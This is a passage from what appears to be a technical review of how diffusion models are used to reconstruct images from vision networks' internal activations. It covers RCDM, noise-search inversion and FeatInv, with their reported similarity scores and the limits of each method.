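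Other influences can also determine an image's content. The clearest evidence is an experiment in which Zhou and colleagues steered towards both a feature and a text prompt describing a great white shark. Across four images, the feature activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, but the subject changed greatly and CLIP scores for matching the prompt ranged from 4.2 to 40.8. Steering towards a particular reference photograph had a similar effect. Zhou and colleagues use these results to argue against adding outside goals, but the results also suggest that a given activation leaves much of the picture undetermined, and the diffusion prior can determine the rest just as a prompt can.

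Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may favour plausible pictures and miss "non-natural but model-relevant evidence". The faint watermark in the earlier example would be such evidence. EnergyDPS could in principle produce the watermark, but the diffusion model would tend to remove it as noise.

### Sampling many images from one representation

In feature inversion, a diffusion model can return several possible originals, whereas a decoder trained on squared error returns their average. When the stripe could be in either of two pixels, an accurate diffusion model outputs (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half, instead of grey.

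Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, used this property in a method called RCDM. They trained a diffusion model on ImageNet, giving it a network's representation of each photograph, usually 2,048 numbers, as an extra input. Sampling repeatedly from one representation produces a set of images to compare. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), which applies RCDM to another network, gives the usual rule for interpreting such a set: the representation contains the qualities that all the images share but not those that vary.

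The rule can fail when the training photographs are unbalanced. In the earlier example, where the activations do not record a stop sign's colour and 95% of the training signs are red, an accurate diffusion model draws a red sign 95% of the time. Bordes and colleagues show seven images for each representation in one comparison. In a set of that size, all the signs would be red about 70% of the time (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70). A viewer would then wrongly conclude that the representation contains the colour.

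As with trained decoders, changing the original photograph is a better test. Bordes and colleagues altered a photograph in several ways, such as turning it grey, rescaling it and shifting it, and checked whether the generated images changed too. Images generated from the representations in the main part of the network reflected changes in scale and the loss of colour, but not vertical shifts. Images generated from the output of the small extra network that some training methods attach did not reflect the loss of colour. Both diffusion models were trained on ImageNet, so a shared preference for typical colours cannot easily explain this difference.

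They also passed the generated images back through the target network and checked whether the original photograph was the nearest match among the validation photographs. The original's average rank was 1.00 for a network trained without labels using Dino, but 5.65 for one trained with labels. The generated images are therefore a less exact guide to the second network's representation.

Bordes and colleagues also made one of the few direct comparisons between a diffusion model and a GAN. When both models generated images from representations chosen in the same way, RCDM's images were slightly more realistic, with an FID of 19.0 against 21.6 for IC-GAN. The comparison is weak evidence about faithfulness, because IC-GAN was designed to produce images from the neighbourhood of a photograph rather than to match its representation exactly.

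### Searching for the starting noise

Another approach leaves the diffusion model unchanged and searches for the noise from which it generates the right image. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Visual Secrets*, minimize

‖F(D(v)) − z‖² + λ TV(D(v)),

where v is the starting noise, D is a latent diffusion model, F is the target network up to the chosen layer, and z is the list of recorded activations. This closely resembles a GAN search, with noise in place of a code. It is also expensive, because each of the 1,500 search steps runs 20 steps of noise removal, or 30,000 in total.

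The table gives structural similarity to the original, averaged over 100 ImageNet images. "Decoder only" is a search that uses the diffusion model's decoder but skips the noise removal.

| Activations inverted | Pixel search | Decoder only | Full diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-50, layer 36 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| ViT-base, layer 5 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
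| CLIP, final output | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The diffusion model helps most in deeper layers. Much of the gain there comes from its decoder, and noise removal adds to it. However, the pixel search was a weak baseline because its stated objective has no penalty. The high similarities for ResNet-50 and ViT-base are good evidence that the activations determine most of the image, because a prior alone could not reproduce the layout of a particular photograph.

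In still deeper layers, the search failed without a text description. At layer 48 of ResNet-50, similarity rose from 0.03 to 0.54 when Zhang and colleagues gave the diffusion model a short description of the background, such as "blue sky" or "snow". The description supplied information that the search had not recovered from the activations, so the improved picture partly reflected the description as well as the network. An inaccurate description could also introduce errors. With the prompt "yellow pickup park along the road", the diffusion model drew a vehicle with the wrong shape, texture and position, and the reconstruction did not improve.

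### FeatInv: a diffusion model trained on feature maps

RCDM usually receives a single vector for the whole image. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) give the diffusion model the target network's last feature map, which still records where in the image each activation occurred. They keep a small version of Stable Diffusion fixed and train an added network, a ControlNet, to adjust Stable Diffusion's activations according to the feature map. Training takes 45 to 60 hours on two GPUs, and each combination of target network and layer needs its own ControlNet.

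Neukirch and colleagues reconstructed 10,000 ImageNet photographs for each of three networks. Cosine similarity compares the activations of the reconstruction with those of the original. The next column gives the share of reconstructions that the network assigned to the same class as the original. As a baseline, they gave the diffusion model only the name and general category of a class, without any features. The last column shows how often the network recognized that class.

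| Target network | Cosine similarity | Same class as original | Class name only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.40 | 63% | 68% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% | 71% |
| SwinV2 (a vision transformer) | 0.57 | 81% | 72% |

The two percentages come from slightly different tests, but they show that keeping the right class is weak evidence of a good reconstruction. The cosine similarities are more informative. When Neukirch and colleagues averaged the feature map over all positions before using it, the similarity fell to between 0.09 and 0.18, so the spatial information clearly affected the result. Even the best value, 0.61, leaves a considerable mismatch. The ControlNet learns to predict noise, and its training doesn't directly penalize differences between the two sets of activations.

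The reconstructions from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 also matched the original colours and fine details much more closely than those from ResNet50. Neukirch and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the networks' features. They trained every ControlNet on ImageNet with the same diffusion model, which supports that explanation, but the three networks also differed in image size and in their own training data.

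FeatInv can also show what one part of the activations contributes. Neukirch and colleagues reduced a chosen component to 25% of its strength, then generated images from the original and altered feature maps with the same random noise. For photographs of indigo buntings, three components mainly affected the sky, the bird's head and breast, and the branches. Because the diffusion model and the noise stay the same, any difference between the images must start with the altered activations. But the diffusion model may add changes of its own in response, for example by redrawing a branch after the bird has become less distinct.

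### Images unlike the diffusion model's training data

A reconstruction test is most demanding when the original is out of distribution for the diffusion model, because details typical of the training data are then more likely to be wrong. These studies include only small tests of this kind. Bordes and colleagues gave their ImageNet-trained model the representations of a Wikimedia Commons picture and a NASA photograph of Earth. They report, judging by eye, that the images generated for the Wikimedia picture matched some of its characteristics.

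Neukirch and colleagues tried FeatInv on artworks, using ConvNeXt's features. The reconstructions kept the subject but departed from the original style more than reconstructions of ordinary photographs did. Either ConvNeXt had discarded the style, or the ControlNet, which was trained on ImageNet, had replaced it with one closer to its training images. The artworks were unlike ImageNet, but Neukirch and colleagues do not show that they were unlike the images used to train Stable Diffusion. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for Zhang and colleagues' results because the diffusion model's training data is private.

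Rathjens and colleagues tested trained decoders with recoloured objects, and the same objects would allow a more precise test of diffusion models. A researcher could reconstruct a green stop sign many times with diffusion models trained on different image collections and count how often each model made the sign red.
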